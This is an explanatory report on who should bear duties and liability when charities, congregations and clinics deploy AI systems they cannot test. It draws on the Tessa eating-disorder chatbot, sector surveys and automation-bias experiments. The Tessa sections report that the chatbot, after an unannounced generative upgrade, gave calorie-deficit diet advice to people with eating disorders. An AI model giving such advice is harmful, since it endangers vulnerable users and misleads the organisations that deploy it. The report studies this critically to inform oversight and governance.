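# Who should be responsible when organisations that use AI have no technical capacity

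## The organisations involved and the problem of a deployer that cannot check its system

Charities, clinics, congregations and other small organisations now offer artificial intelligence (AI) systems to the people they serve, often without staff who can test, configure or monitor them. They usually get the system from a company that built or runs it and may change it later. If the system harms someone, lawmakers, courts and insurers have to decide which organisation should have prevented the harm and which should pay for it. An early and well-documented case is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered on its website from February 2022 until the end of May 2023.

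### The Tessa chatbot

In 2018 NEDA funded a team led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, to look for ways to use technology to reach people who never get treatment for an eating disorder. The team took an existing online prevention course for young women and rewrote it as an introduction and eight conversations. A private company, X2AI (later renamed Cass), supplied the software for the chatbot, Tessa. Tessa was "rule-based", meaning that people wrote the replies in advance and the software chose among them.

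*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how scripted replies could still go wrong. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat" and received a scripted reply praising their hard work. To catch such exchanges, seven members of the team read transcripts every month for six months, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The reading took at most 60 hours, plus eight one-hour meetings. The team could rewrite the scripts itself but needed the company's engineers to fix many of the bugs. It advised others to keep reading transcripts even after a program is finished, because any later change might introduce new faults.

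The researchers also ran a randomised trial of this version, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues, 2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or to a waiting list. At six months, worries about weight and shape had fallen slightly further in the chatbot group (by about a fifth of a standard deviation), and that group's odds of staying below the threshold for a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

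NEDA then offered Tessa to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, though not to people who already had one. Cass ran the service and NEDA paid nothing for it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later in 2022 Cass added generative AI, which composes new answers instead of picking from a list. Michiel Rauws, its founder and chief executive, told KFF Health News for *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* that the change was part of a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question-and-answer feature". The trial had tested Tessa before this change. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warned against assuming that a chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade.

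After Tessa's upgrade, the public still heard descriptions of the old product. NEDA had introduced Tessa on Instagram as "a wellness chatbot" that would teach coping skills, according to Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss*. In May 2023, months after the upgrade, Fitzsimmons-Craft was still assuring the public, in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, that Tessa could not "go off the rails". Rauws said that the generated answers came with disclaimers, and that the weight-loss advice included a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. But when a user asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, whom NEDA had meant to exclude, it replied that its role was to help those "struggling with eating disorders", according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*

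That user was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant with a long history of eating disorders, who tried Tessa in late May after news that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline. Tessa recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice may suit some people, but it can worsen an eating disorder. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and got similar advice. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

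Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, relayed Cass's count that about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages were harmful. She also said, in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), that 5,200 people had used Tessa earlier without complaint. KFF Health News's findings conflict with that claim. In October 2022, NEDA itself passed on screenshots from the head of another eating-disorder charity, in which Tessa steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said this was a scripted line and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team never wrote it. Rauws also described a second episode in early 2023, when NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines. Thompson did not know what he was referring to.

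The two sides disagreed about the contract. Rauws said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass had kept to its terms. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming" and quoted Rauws as still puzzling over how "a closed system" could have produced such content. Neither KFF Health News nor The Wall Street Journal printed the disputed clause. Both accounts could be at least partly true, because a general right to upgrade the service would cover the change even if nobody at NEDA had heard of it. Rauws's early puzzlement counts in NEDA's favour on the question of whether it had notice of the change. If the head of Cass was still calling Tessa a closed system that week,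 it is hard to see how NEDA should have known otherwise.

NEDA said that it would bring Tessa back only as a rule-based program. In October 2026 the "Get Help" menu on NEDA's website offered a screening tool, a treatment finder and advice on helping someone, but no chatbot. The technology has advanced a long way since Tessa. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial in which users of a generative chatbot, some of them at elevated risk of eating disorders, improved more than people on a waiting list. So the fault in Tessa was that the people answerable for it to the public relied on a test of a different system, rather than the use of generative AI in itself.

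### From model developer to affected person

Several parties make, supply, use or are affected by an AI system. A model developer trains the underlying model. A system provider turns the model into a usable product under its own name, and a platform is a service through which others build, configure, host or obtain such systems. Any of these can be a supplier to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its own work. An affected person is anyone the system is used on or who relies on what it produces.

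NEDA is the charity here, and Cass was its system provider. The press accounts do not name the developer of the generative model. They do include a party that a simple chain leaves out, the university team, which had written the content and by 2023 had no part in the chatbot's development. The roles can also overlap. AI Incident Database's *Cass* page lists the company as both developer and deployer of Tessa, and NEDA as a deployer too.

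*The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. A clinic that gave this chatbot to its own waiting list would be the deployer, even though no clinician had written any of it, and the patients would be the affected people. A congregation can also be a deployer. Justin Lester, pastor of Friendship Missionary Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, created an AI version of himself for church members, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Vallejo pastor creates AI version of himself to help preach* (2026). Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself* (2026) reports that it answers members' questions and gives advice around the clock. Members will take its advice as coming from their pastor, whoever supplies the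 software.

Here, a small deployer is an organisation of any size whose staff lack the technical skills to test, configure or monitor the system. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was the largest US charity in its field, but it learned from Instagram that its chatbot was giving diet advice.

### Four kinds of incapacity

"No technical capacity" covers several different troubles, and a cure for one may do nothing for the rest.

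A deployer may be unable to see which model a system runs on, what instructions it has and what changed last month. NEDA could not see this in the software that Cass operated, and neither could Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who had designed the program. After reading Maxwell's exchange, she could only suppose that there had been a bug or "a feature turned on", as she put it in Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*. An engineer on NEDA's staff would have known little more without access to Cass's system. The company that has this information can help by sharing it, above all by giving notice of changes before they take effect, in words that a charity manager can follow.

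NEDA was better able to test Tessa than its statements suggest, because testing a chatbot doesn't require access to its inner workings. Maxwell found the fault in a 35-minute conversation, using only a text box and some knowledge of eating disorders, which people at NEDA also had. One helpline volunteer tried Tessa that spring and got links unrelated to her questions.

It is harder to test enough, and to test again after every change. If failures occurred at random at Cass's figure of one bad message in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 messages for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and a hundred messages would give a chance of less than 10 per cent. In practice failures probably cluster around questions about food and weight, which would explain why Maxwell found failures so quickly, but a tester has to guess beforehand where the clusters are. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026),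 in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that general-purpose models make this difficult because nobody trained them for a single task they could be measured on, and their behaviour changes with each round of prompting and tuning. A small deployer therefore needs somebody else's test results, updated after each upgrade, as well as a few pointed test questions from people who know its clients.

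A deployer that knows exactly what is wrong may still have no power to change the system or bargain over its terms. Rauws said that Cass took less than an hour to fix the flaws users pointed out, but NEDA could not make those fixes itself. It could only complain or switch Tessa off. NEDA paid nothing, so it had no fee to withhold and was badly placed to demand a clause on advance notice. Paying would help only so far because, as Wang and colleagues note, the few companies at the top of the chain hold immense market power. The plausible remedies are minimum terms fixed by law, or joint purchasing by many small organisations.

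Last, the deployer may be unable to pay for harm. If a court makes an award against a charity with no reserves and no insurance, the injured person gets nothing. Insurance or a wealthier supplier can cover the loss, but neither would have helped NEDA find out that its chatbot had changed. Fear of liability can also push an organisation towards automation. In a March 2023 email to helpline volunteers, obtained by KFF Health News, NEDA managers cited new reporting requirements and rising insurance premiums, and announced a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology. Thompson later said that the closure of the helpline and the use of Tessa were separate decisions.

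### Duties, liability and the question to settle

A duty is something a party must do before or during use, whether or not harm follows. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm that has happened. If Cass had owed its customers a duty to announce major changes, then by Thompson's account it would have broken that duty on the day of the upgrade, months before Maxwell typed anything. Cass would have been liable only if the advice had hurt someone.

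Under negligence, the injured person has to show that a party failed to take the care a reasonable party would have taken. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness.

When several parties share the blame, the law also needs a rule for dividing the damages. Suppose a user loses $100,000 and a court assigns 80 per cent of the fault to the system provider and 20 per cent to the charity. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole sum from either, and whichever pays may then try to recover the other's share. Under relative fault, each owes only its own share, so the charity owes $20,000. The difference matters most when the provider is bankrupt. The charity must then pay the full $100,000 under joint and several liability, while under relative fault it pays $20,000 and the user loses the other $80,000.

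Splitting responsibility this way requires someone to establish who did what. Wang and colleagues expect this to become slow and expensive with general-purpose AI, because once several companies have adapted a model, nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. Even with Tessa, a simpler system, the designer and the operator could not agree on where one sentence about snacks had come from.

We therefore need to settle, for each task that makes using AI safer, who should have to do it and who should pay if nobody does. The tasks in Tessa's case were fairly ordinary. One was announcing the upgrade, which only Cass could do. Another was judging whether calorie targets were suitable for NEDA's visitors, which NEDA knew more about than Cass did. Reading the transcripts is harder to assign. The researchers had done it with trained readers in about ten hours a month, and either NEDA or Cass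 might have continued after the launch if Cass had shared the transcripts and somebody had paid for the readers' time.

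## What charities, congregations and clinics can carry out

A university team spent about ten hours a month reading Tessa's transcripts. Most organisations that use AI are smaller than NEDA and have no researchers attached. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of how many organisations use AI and how many have written rules for it. The evidence is mostly indirect on whether anyone at these organisations could test a system, spot a change in it or deal with somebody it had harmed.

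### Charities' use of AI and the means behind it

Zoe Amar, who runs a digital agency, and Nissa Ramsay, a researcher, survey British charities every year for the Charity Digital Skills Report. The 2026 survey had 807 responses, 71 per cent of them from charities with incomes of up to £1 million (Civil Society, *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues*, 2026). That year, 79 per cent of respondents routinely used AI, up from 76 per cent in 2025 and 61 per cent in 2024 (Civil Society, 2025).

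Charities use AI mostly for office work. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of charities use it for administration and project management and 45 per cent for grant fundraising. In the 2025 edition, far fewer used it in ways that affect clients or job applicants: 7 per cent in delivering services, 5 per cent in recruitment and 4 per cent in predictive analytics, according to Institute of Community Directors Australia's *Charity AI skills gap a global threat*. Those shares have probably risen since. Amar told Ballam (2026), in *The Charity Digital Skills Report 2026*, that the proportion of charities using AI "actively and strategically" rose from 25 to 38 per cent in a year.

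The pattern in Canada is similar. Imagine Canada found that 80 per cent of the nonprofits it surveyed used AI, half of them for three or fewer activities. So the typical user asks a chatbot for a draft and reads it before sending it on, which takes little technical capacity. A charity needs far more capacity to run a system like Tessa, which answers clients directly without anyone reading the reply first, and only a minority of charities run one.

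The British survey also comes close to counting small deployers. Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress* (2026) reports that nearly one in four charities described their IT support and hardware as "poor or non-existent", including three in ten small charities and one in ten large ones. Almost two in five said that lacking technical expertise, or a digital lead, was a barrier. The true share of small deployers is probably a good deal higher, because someone who keeps the laptops working and resets passwords counts as decent IT support, but few such people could test a chatbot.

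Boards rarely make up for this. Some 46 per cent of charities have no trustee with relevant digital expertise, and only 12 per cent think their board has a strong grasp of AI, according to the accountancy body ICAEW (2026). In the same survey, 56 per cent of charities worry about relying on AI tools because they lack the skills, according to its introduction in The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026). Buying in those skills has also become harder. Grantmakers funded digital costs for only 17 per cent of charities in 2026, down from 30 per cent the year before, Amar told Ballam.

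These numbers should be discounted somewhat because charities chose whether to answer. Amar (2026), in *AI adoption among charities shows no sign of slowing down*, reported that 88 per cent of the first 240 respondents used AI. The final figure was nine points lower, so the charities that answer first seem to be keener on AI, and those that never answer may be less keen still. The mix of respondents also changes from year to year. The share with a digital strategy fell from 44 to 28 per cent between 2025 and 2026, which Amar thinks is partly because the latest sample is more representative of the sector. If a change in respondents can affect one result that much, a three-point rise in AI use is weak evidence that use has grown. Ordinary small charities probably have less capacity than the survey suggests.

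### A written policy and the ability to follow it

Surveys often use a written AI policy as the sign that an organisation has its AI under control, but even the number of organisations with a policy is uncertain. Civil Society reports that 36 per cent of small British charities have one. In what looks like the same result, Charity Times says that just over a third of small charities and almost four in five large ones "have, or are developing" a policy. Weighting the two groups by their 570 and 211 respondents gives about 47 per cent, close to the 49 per cent implied by ICAEW's figure of 51 per cent without a formal policy. All three outlets are probably reporting answers to the same question, with unfinished drafts counted as policies.

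Policies still being drafted can make up most of such a total. When CAST, a charity that helps others use digital tools, surveyed 164 people between December 2023 and February 2024, 6 per cent had a policy and 25 per cent were working on one. A 2026 survey by Blackbaud, a software company, drew 380 respondents, mostly from large charities, and 30 per cent had a policy, according to Charity Times' *Nine in ten charities using AI but few exploring its ‘true potential’*. That is far below the "almost four in five" of large charities in the other survey. The share of small charities with a finished policy is therefore likely to be well under 36 per cent.

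Even a finished policy may be of little use. Amar, who reviews charities' AI policies for a living, says those "written in a panic after ChatGPT landed" are easy to spot. A rule about what staff may paste into ChatGPT does not help when the supplier of the client database switches on an AI assistant inside it.

Charity Excellence's *From Quiet Use to Strategic Leadership* (2026) draws on thousands of anonymous self-assessments that British charities completed on the organisation's online support platform. It rates each of 14 AI measures red if most charities have done little or nothing, amber if they have made partial progress and green if most have the control in place. In March 2026, policies, staff training and AI risk assessments were amber. Giving a trustee or committee responsibility for AI was red, as was making sure that everyone knows the AI procedures, is trained in them and follows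 them. Charities therefore report more progress in writing rules for AI than in making sure people follow them.

The green ratings were for secure use of AI systems, safeguards for meetings where AI is used, and human review of AI-written funding bids. None of the controls listed by Charity Excellence involves testing a system before clients encounter it. The ratings are also based on charities' assessments of themselves, and charities that fill in a governance questionnaire are likely to be more careful than most. In the Charity Digital Skills Report, 44 per cent of respondents said they were taking no action to manage AI risks.

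Some failures have nothing to do with technical skill. Charity Excellence cites research by The Saltways, which found that over half of the organisations using AI-generated images did not label them consistently, although writing a caption takes no more technical skill than posting the image. Charity Excellence also cites 2025 research by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, which found that only 3 per cent of trustees said their charity used AI. In the same year, 76 per cent of charities in the skills survey said they did. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that size. Many boards evidently do not know what their staff are using, and could find out by asking them.

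Charities report doing least about how AI affects the people they serve. Amar reports that 6 per cent of charities are researching people's experiences of AI or its effects, and that 3 per cent offer support to people whom AI has harmed or might harm. Two years earlier, 5.5 per cent of CAST's respondents said they were collecting data on how AI affected their beneficiaries, though CAST warned that its respondents were probably more digitally confident than the sector as a whole. The questions differed, so the two surveys cannot show a trend, but neither gives reason to think that many charities would find out if their AI system was giving clients bad advice.

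North American figures show a similar pattern in less detail. Hilborn Charity eNews' *AI Equity Project 2025* (2025) reports that half of nonprofits fear AI could harm marginalised communities, but only 15 per cent have any safeguards. It also reports that nonprofits' equity practices fell by 10 per cent over the year, whereas Faunalytics' *Bridging The Gap Between AI Interest And Readiness* reports that the same project's measure fell from 92 to 62 per cent. The two summaries differ too much to establish the trend.

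### Congregations

Barna, a research firm, and Pushpay, which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,306 US church leaders in November and December 2025. A third said their church used AI, 58 per cent said it did not and 8 per cent were unsure, according to Barna's *Technology for Missional Impact* (2026). Sixty-four per cent thought it important for churches to have an AI policy, but only 5 per cent said theirs had one. Even if every church with a policy used AI, only about one in seven AI-using churches would have one.

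Another result in the same survey suggests that the figure for use is too low. When the leaders ticked their church's uses of AI on a list, 36 per cent chose generating images, 31 per cent chose writing newsletters, emails or sermon outlines, and only 33 per cent chose "None / Do not use AI". Barna does not explain the gap between that 33 per cent and the 58 per cent of churches it counts as not using AI. Perhaps a pastor who makes the Sunday slides with an image generator doesn't think of the church as using AI until seeing that use on a list. Barna also notes that some churches may use AI features inside ordinary software without labelling them as AI. In the survey, 84 per cent of the leaders said their church had church management software, and a church that does not know its software includes AI cannot tell its members about it.

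Among leaders of churches with budgets under $500,000, 7 per cent wanted to lead and innovate in technology, compared with 24 per cent of those at churches with budgets over $5 million. Only 19 per cent of all leaders were confident that their church's data could produce meaningful insights with AI, and leaders of smaller churches were less confident. A church with patchy records would also struggle to check whether an AI system treats some members worse than others.

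Barna calls the survey nationally representative, but 644 of the respondents came through Pushpay's invitations and 661 through Barna's own network. Churches on a software company's mailing list are presumably better equipped than most. Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a sounder method. In September 2025, its interviewers telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors chosen at random from a list of all Protestant churches, and the researchers weighted the answers by region and church size. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) reports that these groups were the most likely to use AI in Lifeway's survey. That fits the suspicion that Barna's survey of well-connected churches overstates what other churches can do.

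Other church surveys agree that rules are rare. ChurchTechToday, whose editor, Kenny Jahng, also runs an online community for pastors working with AI, found that 9 per cent of churches had a formal AI policy. Barna's *New Research* found that only 13 per cent of pastors do not use AI at all, and that 24 per cent write or edit sermons with its help. Most of this work is behind the scenes. In the Pushpay survey, 6 per cent of leaders said their church used AI for ideas about pastoral care, and even then members deal with a pastor rather than directly with the AI. The Vallejo pastor whose AI double advises church members around the clock is far from typical, and the risk to his members is correspondingly greater.

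### Clinics and hospitals

Hospitals are a useful comparison because they have resources that charities and churches lack, including standardised patient records and often staff who can analyse them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65 per cent of hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used predictive models, which estimate things such as a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system and 44 per cent had checked it for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, those belonging to a larger system and those that built their own models were more likely to have made these checks.

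The hospitals were reporting on themselves in 2023, so "checked" could mean anything from a careful study to a glance at a dashboard. Their answers also concern predictive models, which are easier to check than a chatbot's advice because a hospital can later compare the model's score with what happened to the patient. Even so, about four in ten hospitals that used these models had not tested their accuracy locally. Poorer and more isolated hospitals were more likely to have skipped this test, so a free clinic with two nurses and a borrowed laptop can hardly be expected to do better.

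More than 60 per cent of US health nonprofits and community organisations are nevertheless experimenting with generative AI, according to Bhatt, Fakeye and Gopez, writing for the consultancy Deloitte. Only 1 per cent have extended it across the organisation, while nearly a third of corporate health care executives said their organisations were operating AI at scale. Even small experiments can affect patients, because those who use a chatbot that a clinic is trying out on its appointments page are already taking its advice.

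Testing for bias is difficult for a small clinic even if it hires a statistician. Suppose that a clinic has 200 patients, 20 of whom speak little English, and that an AI tool decides whom to call back first. The tool makes mistakes with 20 per cent of these 20 patients and 10 per cent of the others. The clinic would expect four mistakes in the smaller group, compared with two from an unbiased tool. But an unbiased tool would make four or more mistakes among 20 patients about 13 per cent of the time by chance, so the clinic couldn't tell whether the tool was biased. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, it would need about 200 patients in each group.

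Staff can check for crude differences in treatment by giving the system the same invented case twice, changing only the patient's name or language. This test won't show how often the system fails real patients. Measuring that takes records pooled from many clinics, which the supplier or a shared service is better placed to collect.

### Evidence from governance documents and incident records

Finch and Butt (2025), in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)*, reviewed 41 documents to see whether existing checklists could make up for a small organisation's missing skills. They coded each document by hand under four headings: the EU AI Act, ethics checklists, international governance frameworks, and differences in capacity between organisations. They conclude that deployers often have to meet operational, ethical and legal duties without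 comparable access to the system's architecture, training data or design rationale, and that small organisations need lighter, auditable procedures.

One study found that the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a checklist, does not cover 69 per cent of known AI security vulnerabilities. A charity could answer every question honestly and still be running an unsafe system, with no way of knowing.

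Finch and Butt's literature review can establish what the rules demand and what the guidance leaves out. They are persuasive on those points, because the lack of access results from who builds the system and would affect even a deployer with excellent staff. They did not observe any charity or town council trying to comply. Their selection rules may also have excluded some studies that did, because a document had to mention the EU AI Act or one of a few named frameworks to qualify. They cannot have applied that rule strictly, because their oldest source dates from 2016, before any of those frameworks existed.

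Records of actual harm would be better evidence if they showed who had been using the system. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and identified the provider and deployer in each. Their main analysis covers 1,901 incidents, all with a provider or deployer registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because the purpose was to compare incidents with what companies tell their investors. It therefore cannot show how often the deployer was a small organisation, since a parish, for example, could be included only if it used a registered company's chatbot.

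Sorting the deployers in all 9,001 incidents by size would still give too low a count of small organisations. About two thirds of the incidents come from a monitor that works from news reports, and a church chatbot that misleads a few parishioners seldom makes the news. The Tessa chatbot did, but it was run by a national charity that was closing its helpline. Deployers are also harder to identify than providers. The researchers had two AI models label the incidents and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Over three runs, agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 on providers and between 0.66 and 0.84 on deployers.

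A charity that checked a large supplier's public filings before signing a contract would learn little about what had gone wrong for other customers. In the study, half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing, and companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

### Ten tasks for a small deployer

The table below sorts ten safety tasks by what a small deployer could manage. "Feasible alone" means ordinary staff could do the task with the access any customer has. "Feasible with help" means they could do a useful part of it if somebody supplied training, money, records or expert time. "Not feasible" means such help would not be enough, so another party has to do the work and pass on the result. These ratings are judgements, because none of the surveys above involved watching an organisation attempt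 the tasks.

A few of the marks depend on how the organisation gets its AI. NEDA could stop using Tessa in a day because Tessa was a separate product on a web page. A church whose membership software now includes an AI assistant may have to give up its membership records to stop using the assistant, unless the supplier provides an off switch. Checking output before it goes out is practical for a letter or a funding bid, though an untrained reader may miss errors. It is impossible for a chatbot that replies to people at any hour.

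Keeping a human alternative to the AI takes people but no technical skill. A charity that adopted AI because it could not afford enough people will find this one of the most expensive tasks on the list.

| Task | Mark | Evidence for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the AI tools in use | Feasible with help | Staff can name the tools they chose, but only the supplier can say what is inside other software. In the Barna survey 58% of leaders said their church used no AI, yet only 33% ticked "none" on a list of uses. |
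| Telling people that AI is in use | Feasible alone | A notice takes no technical skill. Over half of the organisations using AI images do not label them consistently, according to Charity Excellence, but they could. |
| Checking drafts before they go out | Feasible alone | Human review of AI-written funding bids is among the controls that Charity Excellence rates green. |
| Testing accuracy | Feasible with help | Staff can put pointed questions to a system, as one user did with Tessa, but rare faults take thousands of messages to find. Only 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested accuracy locally, as Nong and colleagues found. |
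| Testing for bias | Not feasible | A small organisation has too few clients in each group to tell bias from chance. Among hospitals using predictive models, 44% had tried. |
| Keeping and reading logs | Feasible with help | The supplier has to release the transcripts, and somebody needs time to read them. Half of charities told the skills survey that they lack headspace and capacity, as Charity Times reports. |
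| Noticing a changed version | Not feasible | Only the supplier can see every change, as with Tessa's upgrade. Repeating the same test questions each month would catch some changes and miss others. |
| Taking complaints | Feasible alone | An email address and a person to read it are enough. Putting the fault right usually needs the supplier, as it did with Tessa. |
| Keeping a human alternative | Feasible with help | The obstacle is money, which 63% of charities call a barrier to digital progress, according to Charity Times. |
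| Stopping use | Feasible alone | NEDA managed it within a day. AI built into other software may need an off switch from the supplier. |

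## Whether staff without training can supervise an AI system

Most small organisations can have someone read an AI system's drafts before they go out. Many laws make this person a safeguard by requiring the deployer to appoint someone to watch the system and overrule it when it is wrong. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of AI systems in listed high-risk uses such as recruitment. This oversight protects clients only if the reviewer catches errors, and recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many.

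### From seeing an error to stopping it

To stop an AI system's error, a reviewer has to see the output, have independent grounds to doubt it, have time to check it, have the authority to overrule it, and actually overrule it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job in much the same way. An error gets through if any step fails. If each of the five steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the reviewer would stop only about 59 per cent of errors.

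With a chatbot like Tessa, staff can read a reply only after the client has. Staff also miss other mistakes because the system leaves something out. Suppose a food bank's software ranks families by urgency and a volunteer telephones the top 20. If the software wrongly ranks a family sixtieth, the volunteer won't call them and so won't see the mistake. Omissions are hard to spot even when somebody reads the whole document, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

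Staff's independent grounds for checking an AI system's output usually come from knowing the client. A caseworker who met a client this morning can tell that a letter mentions the wrong benefit, but a volunteer who has only read the AI's summary may not, since the summary could contain the same mistake. Drafting tools can also make independent judgement harder, because they always show their answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI system when they saw its answer before forming their own view.

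Any organisation that adopted AI because it was short of staff will also struggle to find time to supervise it. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, 40 letters would take three hours. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people defer more to AI. Effort does seem to matter, though. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

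In a small office, it can be awkward for a reviewer to challenge an AI system. The reviewer may be a part-time administrator who has to report errors to the director who chose the system. A church volunteer who corrected the answers of a pastor's AI double would, in effect, be correcting the pastor. Even a reviewer who is allowed to overrule the system may let a doubtful answer stand. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, point out that people may follow AI advice against their own judgement because they expect to be blamed if they contradict it and are wrong.

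### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

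Small organisations are most likely to supervise an AI system by checking its drafts. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and all but one sent at least one message containing an error, according to Medical Economics. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without any edits, as epocrates reports, so they must have edited roughly two to three in ten and left the error in. A record that staff "reviewed and edited" a letter is therefore weak evidence that they checked it properly.

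Training may not prevent staff from being misled by an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were more than 20 percentage points lower.

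Only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. But doctors were still misled after 20 hours of training, which is more than most charities could give a volunteer.

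Warnings are cheaper than training, and Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and judged whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one type. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who worked without AI misjudged samples of that type 4 per cent of the time, and those who worked with it did so 35 per cent of the time. Among those who used AI after a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, the figure was 32 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

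The same warning had seemed much more effective in the second experiment, where error rates were about 17 per cent with it and 30 per cent without it. In the first, which had 175 students, some read a figure instead. Those told that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 per cent of the critical samples, compared with 20 per cent for those told that 80 per cent were correct and 29 per cent for those told neither. Only the difference between 13 and 29 per cent was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Suppliers should probably state error rates rather than accuracy rates, since this costs them nothing, but nobody should rely on a warning to make supervision work.

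In the third experiment, more than 80 per cent of participants with AI said they had noticed it making errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17 per cent. They still followed it and made mistakes that people working alone rarely made.

Supervising AI in recruitment is harder, because an error may not be visible in any single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes for each job. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, two white and two from another racial group. Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured white candidates in about 74 per cent of its recommendations for high-status jobs, people favoured them 75 per cent of the time. When it recommended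 only one group for those jobs, people favoured that group about 90 per cent of the time, whichever group it was.

Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13 per cent, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Since the four candidates were about equally good, a careful reviewer could have defended every choice. The discrimination was visible only across many decisions, and a charity that hires twice a year won't make enough of them to see it.

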